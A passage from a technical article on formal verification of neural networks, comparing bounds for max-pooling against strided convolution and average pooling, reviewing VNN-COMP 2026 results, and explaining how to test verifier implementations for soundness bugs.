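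The largest advertised gains come from the smallest samples. Ti-Lin's headline improvement of 78.6% is the difference between 1 and 12 images out of 14 on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. This is a difference in percentage points, so it is not comparable to MaxLin's 110.6%, which is a relative increase in radius. Ti-Lin's lead over MaxLin on the same network is 28.6 points, or four images.

The two papers also share four authors, including the first author, and each paper's own method performs best in its main comparison. The same group implemented both rules and chose the test networks, so the papers are not two independent confirmations. The results may still be correct, and the code for both papers is public.

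Independent evidence on these rules is scarce. The *CAPM* experiments include neither MaxLin nor Ti-Lin. In 2026, Shmuel and Katz tested selective joint constraints on four networks with piecewise linear activations, including a fully connected network with max units. Their method solved 245 of 272 queries, compared with 156 for unmodified Marabou and 40 for joint constraints on all neurons. The network with max units appears to account for 36 of the 272 queries, all about a single digit. The experiment supports using joint constraints sparingly, but it does not test which plane to use for a pooling window.

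A useful independent test would run several thresholds in one verifier, on the same few hundred images, with every ReLU output interval cut off at 0. It should count the images proved for each network, before branching and after a fixed number of splits, and repeat the second count with updated intervals. If the calculation above is right, MaxLin's lead on ReLU networks should shrink when the intervals start at 0, and Ti-Lin's lead under branching should shrink when the verifier updates the intervals.

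## How much looseness max-pooling adds compared with strided convolution

Max-pooling is not the only way to shrink a feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces. A strided convolution applies its filter only at every second position in each direction, which also halves the height and the width. Average pooling replaces each window by its mean. On the 4×4 grid from the first section, the three operations give

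$$\text{maximum: }\begin{pmatrix}4&5\\2&8\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{average: }\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2\\0.75&6\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{stride 2: }\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&7\end{pmatrix}$$

where the strided convolution has the simplest possible filter, a single weight of 1.

For a verifier, the difference is that the last two operations are affine. Ostrovsky and colleagues define a convolution as a weighted sum in which all neurons of the layer share the same weights. In one dimension, with stride $s$, this is

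$$y_i=b+\sum_j w_j\,x_{si+j}.$$

Average pooling has the same form, with $b=0$ and equal weights. Back-substitution inserts such sums exactly, so neither strided convolution nor average pooling adds relaxation error. The ReLUs next to them do, so a fair comparison has to include the ReLUs in both designs.

### Four equal intervals

The two designs can be compared on four pre-ReLU values, $z_1,\dots,z_4$, that vary independently over $[-w,w]$. With max-pooling, each value passes through a ReLU, and a 2×2 window takes the maximum of the results. A convolution with stride 2 computes only one of the four values and passes it through a single ReLU.

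The single ReLU has the upper line $(z+w)/2$ and can take 0 as its lower line. At the centre of the box, the gap between the two lines is $w/2$.

In the pooled design, all four ReLU outputs lie in $[0,w]$. The three largest upper bounds are equal, so the rules of DeepPoly, MaxLin and Ti-Lin all give the constant $w$ as the upper plane. The best lower plane is 0 at the centre, so the gap between the planes there is $w$, twice the gap for the strided convolution.

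The two planes do not contribute equally to that gap. Let $M$ be the largest of the four $z_i$. The average output of the pooled design is

$$\int_0^w P(M>s)\,ds=\int_0^w\Big[1-\Big(\frac{s+w}{2w}\Big)^4\Big]ds=w-\frac{31}{80}w=0.6125\,w.$$

The average output of a single ReLU is $w/4$. Subtracting these averages from those of the planes gives the two errors.

| Design | Gap at the centre | Upper plane too high by | Lower plane too low by |
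|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, ReLU, 2×2 max-pooling | $w$ | $0.39w$ | $0.61w$ |
| Strided convolution, ReLU | $0.5w$ | $0.25w$ | $0.25w$ |

Max-pooling therefore raises the upper error by about half and makes the lower error almost two and a half times as large. The lower error is easier to remove. A linear-programming solver that keeps all the lower planes has no lower error in either design. If it also keeps all the upper planes, its average upper error is $0.38w$ for the pooled window and still $0.25w$ for the single ReLU.

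Shrinking the window from four inputs to two leaves the gap at the centre at $w$. The gap is also $w$ with the 64 inputs of a small PointNet, but nearly all of it lies below the true maximum, because the maximum of 64 values is almost always close to $w$.

Average pooling after the ReLUs gives bounds as tight as the strided convolution's here. Its planes are the averages of the four ReLUs' planes, so the gap is $w/2$ and each error is $0.25w$.

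The result depends on how the designer removes the pooling. Putting the stride into the existing convolution adds no layer. The alternative is to replace the pooling layer by a new strided convolution with its own ReLU, which means that two ReLU layers contribute errors. Suppose that the new filter computes $y=\frac12(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$ from the four ReLU outputs $h_i$. With 0 as every ReLU's lower line, back-substitution gives

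$$y\le\tfrac14(z_1+z_2)+\tfrac w2,\qquad y\in[-w,w],$$

and the second ReLU's upper line turns this into $\frac18(z_1+z_2)+\frac34w$. The gap at the centre is now $0.75w$, so half of the advantage over max-pooling has gone.

A verifier that uses only intervals gives the same output range, $[0,w]$, for all the designs. Max-pooling is at a disadvantage only in analyses that track linear relationships. In those analyses, its constant upper plane also leaves no input terms for later layers to cancel, whereas the single ReLU's upper line keeps a slope of one half.

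### Unequal intervals and dominant inputs

The factor of two relies on equal widths and on independent inputs. For other intervals, let $u_{(1)}$ and $u_{(2)}$ be the two largest upper ends of the ReLU outputs and $m_i$ the midpoint of $z_i$. If no input dominates, the planes from the earlier sections leave a gap of

$$\tfrac12\big(u_{(1)}+u_{(2)}\big)-\max(0,m_1,\dots,m_4)$$

at the centre. A single unstable ReLU with input in $[l,u]$ leaves $\frac12\min(u,-l)$, and a stable one leaves nothing. The last column of the next table gives the gap for average pooling, which is also the mean gap of a strided convolution that computes one of the four values at random.

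| Intervals before the ReLU | Max-pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Four times $[-w,w]$ | $w$ | $0.5w$ |
| $[-w,w]$ and three times $[-\frac w2,\frac w2]$ | $0.75w$ | $0.31w$ |
| $[w,3w]$ and three times $[-w,w]$ | 0 | $0.375w$ |
| Four times $[w,3w]$ | $w$ | 0 |

In the third row, one input dominates, so the maximum is exact even though the other three ReLUs are unstable. Average pooling does worse there because it includes those ReLUs. In the fourth row, all four ReLUs are active and therefore exact, but the maximum is not, because the bounds do not determine which input is largest. Similarly, in branch and bound, one split makes the strided design exact, but the pooled window can still need a relaxation after the verifier has fixed all four ReLUs.

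How often each case occurs depends on the network. As a rough model, suppose that the midpoints are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and that each interval extends a small distance $w$ to either side. A single ReLU needs relaxing if its midpoint $c$ satisfies $|c|<w$, and its gap is then $\frac12(w-|c|)$. With the normal density of 0.40 at zero, the average gap over all outputs is

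$$0.40\int_{-w}^{w}\tfrac12(w-|c|)\,dc=0.20\,w^2.$$

For a pooled window, the main source of error is a close contest between two positive inputs. If their midpoints differ by $d<2w$, the gap is $w-d/2$. The density of $d$ near zero, with both midpoints positive and the other two below them, is

$$12\int_0^\infty\varphi(c)^2\,\Phi(c)^2\,dc\approx0.85,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the distribution function of the normal distribution. These contests contribute $0.85w^2$ to the average gap. Windows whose largest midpoint is near zero add another $0.10w^2$, for a total of $0.95w^2$.

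In this model, a pooled output is about 2.6 times as likely to need relaxing as a strided one, and the average gap is 4.7 times as large. The disadvantage can therefore exceed the factor of two found for equal intervals. It may be larger for small perturbations, which are the ones verifiers can usually handle.

Correlation between neighbouring outputs of a filter can make the bounds on max-pooling looser or tighter. Neighbours tend to have similar values, so the largest inputs to a pool should be close more often than in the model. But neighbours also tend to move together under a perturbation, so a verifier that back-substitutes their difference can often show that one stays larger. A verifier that uses only the input intervals still has to handle the close values, but can't use the shared movement to tighten its bounds.

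Max-pooling also gives the verifier more to compute. The convolution before it runs at full resolution, so for a layer with 32 channels of 24×24 values, the verifier needs intervals for 18,432 neurons and then has to handle 4,608 pooling windows. A convolution with stride 2 has only 4,608 neurons in total. If a complete verifier has to split an output into linear cases, a strided output has two and a pooled one has five, since any of the four inputs or zero can be the largest.

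### Comparisons between trained networks

This does not show that a trained network with strided convolutions has a larger certified radius than one with max-pooling. Training gives the two networks different weights, and one may be more robust than the other regardless of what the verifier can prove.

*The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) compares attacks on networks with and without pooling on the CIFAR-10 image set. The networks without pooling include Conv-Small, which replaces each max-pooling layer with a 1×1 convolution; Conv-Large, which uses a 3×3 convolution instead; and Conv-Strided, which merges each pooling layer and the convolution before it into one strided convolution. The attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the error fastest.

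The network with max-pooling was more robust than Conv-Small and Conv-Strided. According to the paper, this is because a pooled value changes only with the largest input, whereas a random perturbation generally changes a ReLU's output.

The result is a reason not to assume that the design with tighter bounds is also more robust, but it is weak evidence about robustness itself. The attack takes a single step, using the gradient at the original image. Through a max-pooling layer, that gradient reaches only the largest input, so it carries no information about a second input that could overtake it. Inactive ReLUs also block gradients, but both designs contain ReLUs. Conv-Small may also do badly because its 1×1 filter with stride 2 ignores three of the four values in each window, which discards information.

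The experiment also does not measure certified accuracy. If max-pooling makes a network harder to attack but loosens its bounds, certified accuracy could be higher or lower than with strided convolution.

The studies of pooling bounds do not establish how much looseness max-pooling adds compared with strided convolution. The networks in the main comparison by Xiao and colleagues all contain max-pooling. *CAPM* came closer to a matched design by adding max-pooling layers to three standard networks and adjusting stride and padding to keep the number of parameters similar, but its tables give results only for the pooled versions. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, with $\varepsilon=0.0006$, DeepPoly took three days for 100 images and PRIMA took six and a half. Without the same measurement on the original network, we cannot tell how much of that time is due to pooling.

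A matched experiment would train max-pooling and strided-convolution networks on the same data with the same method, using several random starts, and run the same verifier on both. It should report three shares of all test images: those the network classifies correctly, those it also classifies correctly under a strong attack, and those the verifier proves robust. The difference between the second and third shares shows how many robust images the verifier may be failing to prove, and the second share roughly indicates how robust the networks are.

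Comparing pooled and strided networks requires the share of all test images that are proved robust. Xiao and colleagues and *CAPM* both divide by the number of correctly classified images, which is fine for comparing verifiers on one network but misleading for comparing networks. Suppose a pooled network classifies 90% of images correctly and a verifier proves 60% of those robust, while a strided network classifies 80% correctly and has 65% of those proved robust. The strided network has the higher percentage of correctly classified images proved robust, but the lower percentage of all images, 52% compared with 54%.

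### Networks with pooling at VNN-COMP

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for the same four pooling benchmarks as in the previous year. VGGNet16 and the traffic-sign benchmark have moved from the extended to the regular track.

The winner was again α,β-CROWN. It solved 99 of the 108 pooling instances.

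| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CCTSDB (traffic-sign detection) | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Only 29 of these answers are proofs. A tool can disprove a property by using an attack to find one counterexample, which requires no pooling bound, so only the proofs are evidence about relaxations. The 11 proofs for CCTSDB are for properties with only two effective input dimensions. A verifier can split such a small input region into pieces small enough that even loose bounds suffice. Four tools solved that benchmark completely.

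VGGNet16 is a demanding test, with about 1.5 million pooling windows. Besides α,β-CROWN, three tools proved instances. Vibecheck, a new verifier written with an AI coding assistant, proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. All four tools used a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and the time limits averaged 20 minutes per instance. This is considerable progress since the *CAPM* experiments, where α,β-CROWN's branching step needed too much memory or time even on small digit-recognition networks.

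Even so, a full score on VGGNet16 does not mean that verifiers can handle max-pooling at that scale in general. The perturbations range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. After VGG16's first two convolutions, which have 3×3 filters, a single pixel can influence at most 5×5 positions per channel. These positions fall into at most nine of the first pooling layer's 12,544 windows per channel. Every other window has constant inputs, so its maximum is exact. Some of the 18 instances are presumably much harder than others, and the benchmark's description does not state the magnitude of the perturbations.

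At the other extreme, no tool proved any instance on the traffic-sign networks. Vibecheck disproved 22 and PyRAT one. At least 36 of the 45 properties are false, so at most nine could be proved. These networks also restrict weights or activations to $-1$ and 1 with the sign function, which is hard to relax because it jumps at zero, so pooling may not be why those nine remain open.

These scores mainly reflect how the benchmark designers chose the instances, so comparing them with scores for networks without pooling doesn't show how pooling affects verification. α,β-CROWN solved 100% of the instances on VGGNet16, but 80% on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose networks have no max-pooling, and 88.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that a basic linear-bound method could already verify and has a time limit of 100 seconds, whereas the VGGNet16 benchmark includes single-pixel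 perturbations and allows far more time.

The number of tools that can handle a benchmark is a little more informative. Nine tools solved at least one CIFAR-100 instance, compared with four for VGGNet16 and three for the traffic signs. Size and support for max-pooling each explain part of this difference. Bright currently handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. A designer who avoids max-pooling can choose from more verifiers and compare their answers.

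Benchmark designers sometimes change a network to make verification easier. For the object detector YOLOv2, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network "for simplicity of verification". The original backbone contains max-pooling, and the overview of benchmarks lists none for the new version. However, the stated reason doesn't single out max-pooling, and the smaller size probably mattered more than any removal of max-pooling. For their vision transformers, the same team reduced the number of layers and replaced one kind of normalisation with another. The VGGNet16 benchmark still has its max-pooling layers.

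### Replacing the pooling or keeping it

A designer who has not yet trained a network can avoid max-pooling cheaply. Putting a stride of 2 into the convolution before each pooling layer adds no parameters and saves three quarters of that convolution's work. Replacing each pooling layer by a new 3×3 strided convolution costs more. VGG16 has five pooling layers, with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels, so this would add

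$$9\,(64^2+128^2+256^2+512^2+512^2)\approx5.5\text{ million}$$

weights, or about 4% of the network, together with a new ReLU for each of the 1.5 million windows.

The change's effect on accuracy depends on the task. Max-pooling detects a feature anywhere in the window. If a window contains 0, 0, 0 and 8, the maximum is 8, and it stays 8 if the strong response moves to another corner. Average pooling gives 2, the same value as for four weak responses of 2. The simple strided filter from the beginning of this section gives 8 or 0, depending on the corner. A trained filter can compensate for some of this because it covers a larger area, but the designer has to train both versions to know how much accuracy is lost.

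Replacing max-pooling in a trained network with strided convolution or average pooling requires retraining, because neither computes the maximum and the swap changes the network's outputs. A proof about the new network does not carry over to the old one, so if the network is already in use, or if the goal is to check the safety of a particular published model, the verifier has to handle the original max-pooling. Of these changes, only rewriting the maximum with ReLUs preserves the function.

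Some architectures limit the choice further. PointNet's output, for example, must not depend on the order of the points, which rules out strided convolution but not average pooling. However, averaging dilutes a feature that only a few points show.

Retraining can also help without changing the architecture. Training with interval bounds penalises a network whenever interval analysis cannot confirm the right class. Xiao and colleagues tested a 64-point PointNet trained this way, and DeepPoly, 3DCertify and Ti-Lin each proved 88.3% of the cases, so DeepPoly's constant bound did as well as the tighter planes. This fits the model calculation, since interval analysis loses no more at a pooling window than at a strided ReLU. If a designer can retrain the network but needs to keep the maximum, such training may be better than changing the pooling layer, provided the network remains accurate enough.

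## Checking that an implementation is sound

A verifier can use a correct formula for max-pooling and still return unsound bounds because of a bug in its code. It can then "prove" that a fragile network is robust. This false proof looks exactly like a correct one, so developers have to search for such bugs deliberately.

### Errors specific to max-pooling

The threshold bound needs $t\ge L$. Suppose a program takes the smallest lower end in the window instead of the largest. In the example window without $x_4$, this gives $t=0$ and the plane

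$$U_0=x_1+\tfrac32(x_2-1)+x_3.$$

At $x=(0,1,0)$ the plane equals 0, but the maximum is 1. At the other seven corners the plane equals or exceeds the maximum, so a few spot checks could easily miss the error.

Intervals of zero width cause a different failure. An inactive ReLU has the output interval $[0,0]$, so its position $r_i$ is $0/0$. The threshold bound never uses this position, but programs that process a whole layer at once often compute every slope first and then multiply the unwanted ones by zero. In floating-point arithmetic, $0/0$ gives NaN ("not a number"), and NaN times zero is still NaN. The NaN then spreads through back-substitution. Because NaN does not count as below zero, a program that reports "robust" unless it finds a bound below zero will report "robust" without a valid proof.

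A common way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a small number $\delta$ to every denominator. This lowers the slopes, so the plane can fall below an input by up to $\delta$, and the program must add $\delta$ to the constant to restore soundness. Replacing zero widths with 1 before dividing is simpler. Tied intervals can also empty the window during the dropping step described earlier, so that the program takes the maximum of an empty list.

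Padding adds positions around the edge of a feature map. In max-pooling, PyTorch and similar frameworks treat these positions as minus infinity, so they never supply the maximum. If a window has one real input in $[-3,-1]$ and three padded positions, its output lies in $[-3,-1]$, but a verifier that fills the padding with zeros computes an output of exactly 0. If the next layer adds 2, the verifier reports that the result is always 2, although the network can produce $-1$. A ReLU layer directly before or after the pooling hides this error, because an extra 0 then makes no difference. Giving padded positions the interval $[-\infty,-\infty]$ also fails, because its width is computed as NaN. The verifier should instead leave padded positions out of the window.

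With 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, the windows overlap, and one input can belong to four of them. Back-substitution must add the coefficients an input receives from all its windows. Suppose $p_1=\max(x_1,x_2)$ and $p_2=\max(x_2,x_3)$, with $x_2\in[-2,-1]$ and the other two inputs in $[-4,-3]$. Both maxima equal $x_2$, so their sum lies in $[-4,-2]$. A program that overwrites the first coefficient instead of adding to it returns $[-2,-1]$.

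Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that auto_LiRPA once treated the stride of average pooling as equal to the window size, and so returned unsound bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the error.

Rounding can make a bound unsound even when its formula is correct. Ti-Lin's upper plane for the example window has a slope of 0.6 for $x_1$. The nearest double-precision number is slightly smaller than 0.6, so at $(5,1,0)$ the stored plane is about $1.1\times10^{-16}$ below the maximum of 5. A test in double precision misses this error because it rounds $0.6\cdot5$ to exactly 3. The test should use exact fractions, and the verifier should round its slopes and constants upwards for upper planes.

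The network's own arithmetic also rounds. As *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains, the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of its terms. In single precision, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Max-pooling only copies one of its inputs, so it adds no rounding error, but the convolutions before it do. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that idealised network models leave out the number formats and numerical optimisations of the deployed system. A proof in real arithmetic may therefore not cover the program that runs. Verifying the network's code directly is not yet practical, because general software verifiers scale poorly to large networks and, in some settings, often give wrong answers.

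### Testing a single window

To test an upper plane $V$, evaluate it at every corner of the box and compare it with the maximum. The corners suffice because every point $x$ of the box is a weighted average of corners $c$, with some weights $\pi_c$. Since $V$ is linear and the maximum is convex,

$$V(x)=\sum_c\pi_cV(c)\;\ge\;\sum_c\pi_c\max_ic_i\;\ge\;\max_ix_i.$$

A 3×3 window has only 512 corners, few enough to check them all. For windows with too many corners, checking $n+1$ of them is enough. The first is the corner where $V$ is smallest, and each of the others is reached from it by raising a single input from its lower to its upper end. If $V$ is at least the maximum at all these corners, then it lies on or above a sound threshold bound, by the argument in the section on the convex hull. The faulty plane $U_0$ fails this test at the first corner, $(0,1,0)$.

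Checking the corners of the box is not enough for a lower plane. The plane $1+0.8x_1$ does not exceed the maximum at any corner of the example box, but at $(1,1,0)$ it equals 1.8, while the maximum is 1. A lower plane without a constant is sound if its coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, because a weighted average of the inputs never exceeds their maximum.

This check is too strict for CNN-Cert, whose lower plane $0.6x_1+0.5x_2-0.5$ is sound although its coefficients sum to 1.1. An exact test for any lower plane caps the inputs at a value $s$. It sets each input with a positive coefficient to $\min(u_i,s)$ and every other input to its lower end, then compares the plane with the maximum at that point. The test repeats this for $s=L$ and for every upper end above $L$.

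These points suffice because, for a given cap, the plane comes closest to the cap when the inputs with positive coefficients are as large as possible. The gap is then a convex function of $s$ whose slope changes only at the inputs' upper ends, so its minimum is at one of the values tested. For CNN-Cert's plane, the gaps at $(1,1,0)$, $(2,2,0)$, $(3,3,0)$ and $(5,3,0)$ are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 1. The plane $1+0.8x_1$ fails the check at the first point.

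The test windows should include negative lower ends, ties, zero-width intervals and dominant inputs. A plane that is far too high still passes the soundness test, so the program should also compare centre values with the known optimum. For MaxLin and Ti-Lin, when no input dominates, the upper plane's centre value should be $\frac12(u_{(1)}+u_{(2)})$.

### Sampling through the whole network

Running the whole network can test whether the program connects the pooling windows correctly, which tests on single windows can't do. The test should compare every pooled value with its stored interval and both planes. Checking only the final scores is a weak test, because slack in other layers can hide an unsound plane. The inputs should come from the permitted region and include random points, corners of the region and the results of attacks.

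A violation proves that the program is wrong, but a clean run does not prove that it is right. The faulty plane $U_0$ lies below the maximum only where

$$x_1+\tfrac12(x_2-1)+x_3<1.$$

This region fills one sixtieth of the box, so a hundred random points all miss it about 19% of the time. In a window with eight inputs in $[0,5]$ and one in $[1,3]$, the same error affects a fraction $1/(5^8\cdot9!)$ of the box, about one part in 140 billion. The corner test finds the error in both windows.

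Attacks can also fail to expose unsound results. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported verifying every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to expose soundness errors. They chose each counterexample in advance and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also trained the network to resist attacks, so that ordinary searches would not find the counterexample, and discarded any instance on which a stronger attack succeeded. The benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Any claimed proof on one of these instances is false. But a verifier that always answers "unknown" also passes, so passing does not guarantee soundness.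 Developers could train networks with max-pooling in the same way.

### Proving a rule for all inputs

ConstraintFlow makes it possible to prove a pooling rule instead of testing it. The developer states which bounds the verifier stores for each neuron and what they must satisfy. For DeepPoly, these are the ends of an interval and two planes, all of which must enclose the neuron's value. The pooling rule then computes these four bounds from the list of inputs:

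$$(l,\,u,\,\text{lower},\,\text{upper})=\begin{cases}(\max_il_i,\;\max_iu_i,\;x_k,\;x_k)&\text{if }l_k\ge u_j\text{ for all }j\ne k,\\(\max_il_i,\;\max_iu_i,\;\max_il_i,\;\max_iu_i)&\text{if there is no such }k.\end{cases}$$

This is the new DeepPoly rule from the section on simplifying the window. It differs from the standard implementation only in allowing equality in the first case.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that also handles ties. If several inputs pass the test, the rule uses their average for both planes. Two inputs can both pass only if they are fixed at the same value, so averaging loses no precision. For four inactive ReLUs, for example, the result is exactly 0.

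To prove a rule, the system turns each case into a question for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The inputs, their intervals and their planes are all unknowns. The solver looks for values that meet four conditions:

- Every input satisfies its stored bounds.
- The condition for this case of the rule holds.
- The output is the maximum of the inputs.
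- At least one of the new bounds fails to enclose the output.

If the solver shows that no such values exist, this case of the rule is sound for all intervals and inputs. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. The example window with $x=(0,1,0)$ would be a counterexample to a rule that takes the smallest lower end as its threshold. To express $m=\max_il_i$, the system requires $m$ to equal at least one $l_i$ and to be no smaller than any of them.

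The proof must also hold for networks of any shape. Singh and colleagues' procedure, ProveSound, represents only the neurons that the rule uses, without assumptions about how the rest of the network connects them. They prove that a rule verified this way is sound in every network within a stated size limit. For max-pooling, the limit is ten inputs per window, which covers 3×3 windows but not a PointNet with 64 points. The rule for the maximum of two inputs has no size limit, and its proof for DeepPoly took 2.6 seconds. A developer can apply that rule repeatedly to cover larger windows, though the bounds are usually looser.

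The next table gives the solver's times for max-pooling with up to ten inputs. DeepZ and RefineZono are verifiers that describe neurons using shared noise variables. For the last two columns, the experimenters put random errors into the rules, such as replacing a maximum with a minimum.

| Rule | Proof, 2024 | Proof, 2025 | Finding an error, 2024 | Finding an error, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 4.4 s | 4.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
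| DeepPoly | 370 s | 197 s | 81 s | 1,396 s |
| DeepZ | 444 s | 365 s | 407 s | 1,781 s |
| RefineZono | 400 s | 376 s | 361 s | 1,452 s |

The 2024 figures come from the ConstraintFlow paper. In it, Singh and colleagues say that refuting a rule with several inputs is always faster than proving it, because one counterexample is enough. The 2025 figures contradict this for max-pooling. Because the errors were random, the two systems can't be fairly compared by how long they took to find them.

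The 2025 paper also reports proofs in about one second for max-pooling in two new variants of DeepPoly. However, it gives exactly the same times for the absolute-value function in another table, so at least one set of times is probably in the wrong place.

Neither paper includes proofs for MaxLin's or Ti-Lin's planes, but the short proof for $U_t$ in the section on upper bounds covers both, for windows of any size.

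### From a proved rule to a correct program

An implementation can be unsound even if its rule has been proved sound. The solver works with exact real numbers, so the proof does not cover rounding. The proof also takes the list of inputs to each maximum as given, which leaves errors in handling strides, padding or overlaps unchecked.

Extending the bounds from single neurons to whole layers can also introduce errors. In the paper on Neuton, a system that automates this step, Singh and colleagues describe multiplying a list of $n$ numbers by an $n\times n$ table. The list can apply to the rows or the columns, and both versions run without an error message, but only one is right. In a layer with four windows of four inputs, for example, a program could use the threshold of the second window for the second input of every window. With five windows, the sizes would not match and the program would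 stop. Test layers should therefore have different numbers of windows and inputs per window.

Neuton generates the layer-level code from a ConstraintFlow rule, and Singh and colleagues prove that the translation preserves the rule's meaning. In their tests with eight verifiers on 32 networks, Neuton was competitive with hand-optimised libraries.

A language model can also write the rules themselves. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025), a model proposes rules in ConstraintFlow's language and ProveSound checks them. If a rule fails, the model receives the counterexample and a score that measures how far the rule is from being sound. The search ends when the score reaches zero.

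Their worked example is HardSigmoid, a piecewise linear activation, rather than a maximum. For max-pooling, this stopping rule would accept either DeepPoly's constant or MaxLin's plane, because both are sound. There is also little for the search to find for max-pooling, since no upper plane computed from the intervals alone can improve on the whole family of threshold bounds.

### Finding out what a tool supports

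Benchmark results are only partial evidence that an implementation is sound. α,β-CROWN's full score on VGGNet16 does not show that it handles overlapping or padded windows correctly, because VGG16's pooling windows are 2×2 with stride 2 and no padding. Xiao and colleagues ran ERAN with both DeepPoly's constant bound and 3DCertify's planes, so the tool's name does not identify the relaxation. Ostrovsky and colleagues used Marabou on networks with max-pooling, but running times do not show which strides or padding Marabou accepts.

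Support can also change between versions, so before relying on any of these tools, or on NNV, users should check the installed version's documentation and run small networks with known answers. A sound tool may return a wider range than the one in the second column, but never a narrower one.

| Test | True output range | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| The example window | $[1,5]$ | An upper bound below 5 or a lower bound above 1 |
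| Four inputs fixed at 0 | 0 | NaN or a crash |
| One input in $[-3,-1]$, three padded positions | $[-3,-1]$ | 0, from padding with zeros |
| The sum of the two overlapping windows above | $[-4,-2]$ | $[-2,-1]$, from overwritten coefficients |

To identify which upper plane a tool uses, one can also run it on the example window with branching switched off, request upper bounds on $p-\frac12x_1$ and $p-\frac12x_1-\frac12x_2$, and compare them with the values for each rule in the section on choosing the upper bound. If the tool returns the exact values, 3 and 2, it probably tunes the threshold or uses the full convex hull.

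Some tools do not accept connections that skip the pooling layer. For these tools, a second pooling window can output $x_1$ if its other three inputs are fixed at $-1$, because $x_1$ is then always the largest. A third window can output $x_2$ in the same way.
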